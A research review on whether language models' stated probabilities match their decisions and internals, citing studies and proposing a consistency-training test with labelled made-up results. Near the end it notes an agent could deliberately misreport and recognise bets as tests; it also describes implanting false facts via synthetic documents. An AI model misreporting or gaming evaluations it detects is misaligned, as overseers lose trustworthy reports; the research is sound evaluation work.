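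For the strongest models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time. A single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models were much less predictable, and their choices changed when equivalent decisions were worded differently. They often required a higher probability before acting when the prompt described the decision as a bet.

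In strong models, stated probabilities already match decisions fairly well, but consistency training could weaken this link if it penalizes only the stated numbers. Yamin and colleagues also used the law of total probability to test whether the stated probabilities were consistent with each other. The models whose decisions best matched their stated probabilities did not necessarily do well on this test.

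### Right answers and wrong completions

The text a model writes for a user can also conflict with its answers to direct questions. *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues, 2026) compares models' multiple-choice answers with the probabilities they assign to the next words of a text. In one example, the prompt gives statistics on hospital workers, 18% of whom work in surgical wards, and introduces a worker called Sam without naming Sam's ward. The last column follows from the law of total probability.

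| Condition | Surgical wards | Other wards | All workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnout | 8% | 16% | 14.6% |
| Anxiety | 13% | 10% | 10.5% |
| Depression | 7% | 5% | 5.4% |

Asked how likely Sam is to suffer from anxiety, Llama 3.3 70B gave the correct option, 11%, a probability of 99.96%. The researchers then had it continue a reply that ended "Sam is most likely to suffer from". It gave "anxiety" a probability of 99.08%, although burnout is more likely. In the explanation that followed, it calculated all three overall rates correctly but still concluded that anxiety had the highest rate.

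The 99.08% is the model's probability of writing a particular word, not its estimate of Sam's risk, so the error is in which condition it ranked first. The two prompts also differ slightly, since the first is about the probability of anxiety and the second is about the most likely condition. But a model that can combine the rates to answer the first has what it needs to answer the second.

Mondal and colleagues found the same pattern across ten open models. Most of the models answered multiple-choice questions about coin flips correctly. When the text mentioned an earlier flip, their multiple-choice answers stayed mostly right, but their completions often favoured a less likely outcome. With statistics like those in the table, the models rarely favoured the most likely diagnosis. Training that made the stated percentages coherent could leave such completions unchanged.

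### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look for probabilities in a model's internal activity. In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) took the internal representation, or embedding, of questions about dice in Google's Gemma 2 9B and trained a second network to compress each one into ten numbers. They required that flipping the sign of one of these numbers turn the representation of an event into that of its complement. Reversing the sign of log-odds likewise changes a probability p into 1 − p, so the researchers treated that number as log-odds and converted it into a probability. The second network received neither the true probabilities nor the ones that Gemma stated.

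The table shows the results on 480 new events and their complements.

| Probabilities | Average residual for an event and its complement | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | 13.7 points | 0.093 |
| Stated, each divided by the pair's total | 0.2 points | 0.101 |
| Recovered from embeddings | 3.8 points | 0.101 |

The recovered probabilities had a correlation of 0.90 with the stated ones. They were much more coherent but no more accurate, and rescaling the stated probabilities did as well. These results give little sign that the models had better estimates than the ones they stated, although Zhu and colleagues suggest that models may lose important information when they put probabilities into words.

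They also trained a simpler probe to predict the true probabilities. It was almost perfect on the questions it was trained on and useless on new ones. A probe can therefore output the right numbers without having found an estimate that the model uses.

A model may not act on information that a probe can reliably recover from it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b move through a small maze with a key and a locked door. Before the model reasoned, probes decoded with 100% accuracy whether it had the key and whether the door was open. After it reasoned, their accuracy fell to about 89%, yet its moves fitted the decoded information better. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and moved that way anyway. A model's decisions are therefore better evidence of the effects of consistency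 training than probe readings are.

### A proposed test for a consistency-trained model

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether training changes more than a model's direct answers. They gave Llama 3.3 70B false facts, for example that bakers typically bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, and looked for them in related work, such as code for a smart oven or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Directly editing parts of the network often changed one aspect or consequence of a fact without the rest. Training on thousands of synthetic documents usually changed related answers too, but not always. A model trained to accept a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

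A similar test could show what consistency training has changed. Researchers have run several parts of the design proposed below, but none of these studies combines them for a model trained on numerical constraints.

Researchers can train one copy of the model with the consistency penalty and a control copy on the same data without it. Any difference between the two then comes from the penalty. Dragonevskiy's experiments used this comparison.

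If the training covers complements and sets of exclusive outcomes, the test should include the law of total probability and the product rule. A model cannot satisfy the product rule by answering 50% to everything. The test should also use new phrasings. When Dragonevskiy tried a new phrase for "not", most of the improvement carried over, but the typical guaranteed profit rose from almost zero to 0.005.

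A model trained to resist one misleading cue may still follow others. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) compares four ways of training models to resist misleading cues. One method reduced cue-following by 0.20 on the cue used in training but by almost nothing on other cues. The other three reduced it by 0.07 to 0.23 on cues not used in training.

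Testers need to ask for each number and each decision in a separate conversation, because a model that sees all the questions can make its answers consistent by choosing a total and dividing it. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) applies the same reasoning to personality-style questionnaires. If a model's behaviour matches its self-description only when that description is still in the conversation, the match may result from priming.

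Each question also needs several runs. In two models that Smolin and Wilder examined, about half the variation in the stated probability for a case depended on which line of reasoning the model happened to follow. A report and a decision can therefore differ by chance, so testers need to estimate how large a gap between them chance alone would produce.

**Decisions that play no part in training.** Smolin and Wilder's prompts describe one choice in three equivalent ways. A model should act if the probability is above 20%, if missing the event costs four times as much as a false alarm, or if a bet gains four points when the event happens and loses one when it does not. In general, if the ratio is r to 1, the model should act when the probability exceeds:

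1 / (r + 1)

The cutoffs must lie between the values the test is meant to distinguish. Smolin and Wilder used 5%, 10%, 20% and 33%. A model that states 40% but acts on 60% would make choices consistent with its stated estimate at all four, and only a cutoff between 40% and 60% would expose the discrepancy. With enough cutoffs, the point where the model changes its choice gives an implied probability, which the researcher can test against the same constraints as the stated ones.

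Caution about betting could distort these implied probabilities. If a model pays at most 50 cents for a ticket with a 60% chance of winning $1, its implied probabilities for an event and its complement will add up to less than 100%, even if its estimates are coherent. The researcher could measure this caution by offering the same bets on dice with known odds, then adjust for it.

When questions have known answers, researchers can measure the accuracy and calibration of both the model's stated probabilities and those implied by its decisions. These can be resolved questions kept out of the training data or questions with exact answers, like Potash's.

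### What the results would mean

The table shows made-up results for a control copy and four models trained with the penalty. Residuals are in percentage points, and the noise floor is about 4 points.

| | Reports, trained constraints | Reports, new constraints and wordings | Decisions | Brier score, reports | Brier score, decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
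| Model A | 4 | 6 | 6 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Model B | 4 | 6 | 6 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Model C | 4 | 6 | 20 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Model D | 4 | 19 | 20 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

Model A's estimates have improved. They fit constraints that it never trained on, its decisions have changed with them, and both the estimates and the decisions are more accurate. Its calibration still needs a separate check.

Model B's estimates have become consistent with each other but less accurate. A model that answers 50% to everything gets a Brier score of 0.25, but a model that mixes confident right and wrong answers can get the same score. Calibration helps to tell these cases apart. If half the events happen, the first model is perfectly calibrated and the second is poorly calibrated.

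Model C's stated probabilities agree with each other, but its decisions contradict each other as much as before. This would be easy to mistake for success, because the stated probabilities are more coherent and more accurate than the control's. The improvement would help someone who only reads the model's forecasts, but not someone who lets it place orders or choose treatments. If the control's reports and decisions had differed as much as Model C's, the difference would not be an effect of the penalty.

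Model D has learned a narrower rule, such as subtracting from 100% whenever a question contains the word "not". Its decisions have not changed, but tests with new constraints and wordings would already have shown that the training did not generalize.

Real results would probably fall between these cases. If the residual in decisions fell from 20 points to 12 while the residual in reports fell to 6, the training would have changed the estimates behind the decisions somewhat, but the reports more. Small samples could also make Models A and C hard to tell apart, because a yes-or-no decision gives less information than a stated percentage. The test therefore needs more runs for decisions than for reports.

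A result like Model A's would still apply only to the kinds of decision tested. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated enough agent could deliberately misreport and still pass their tests, and a model that recognised the bets as a test could choose bets that match its stated numbers. Placing some decisions inside ordinary work, as Slocum and colleagues did with the oven code, would make them harder to recognise as tests.
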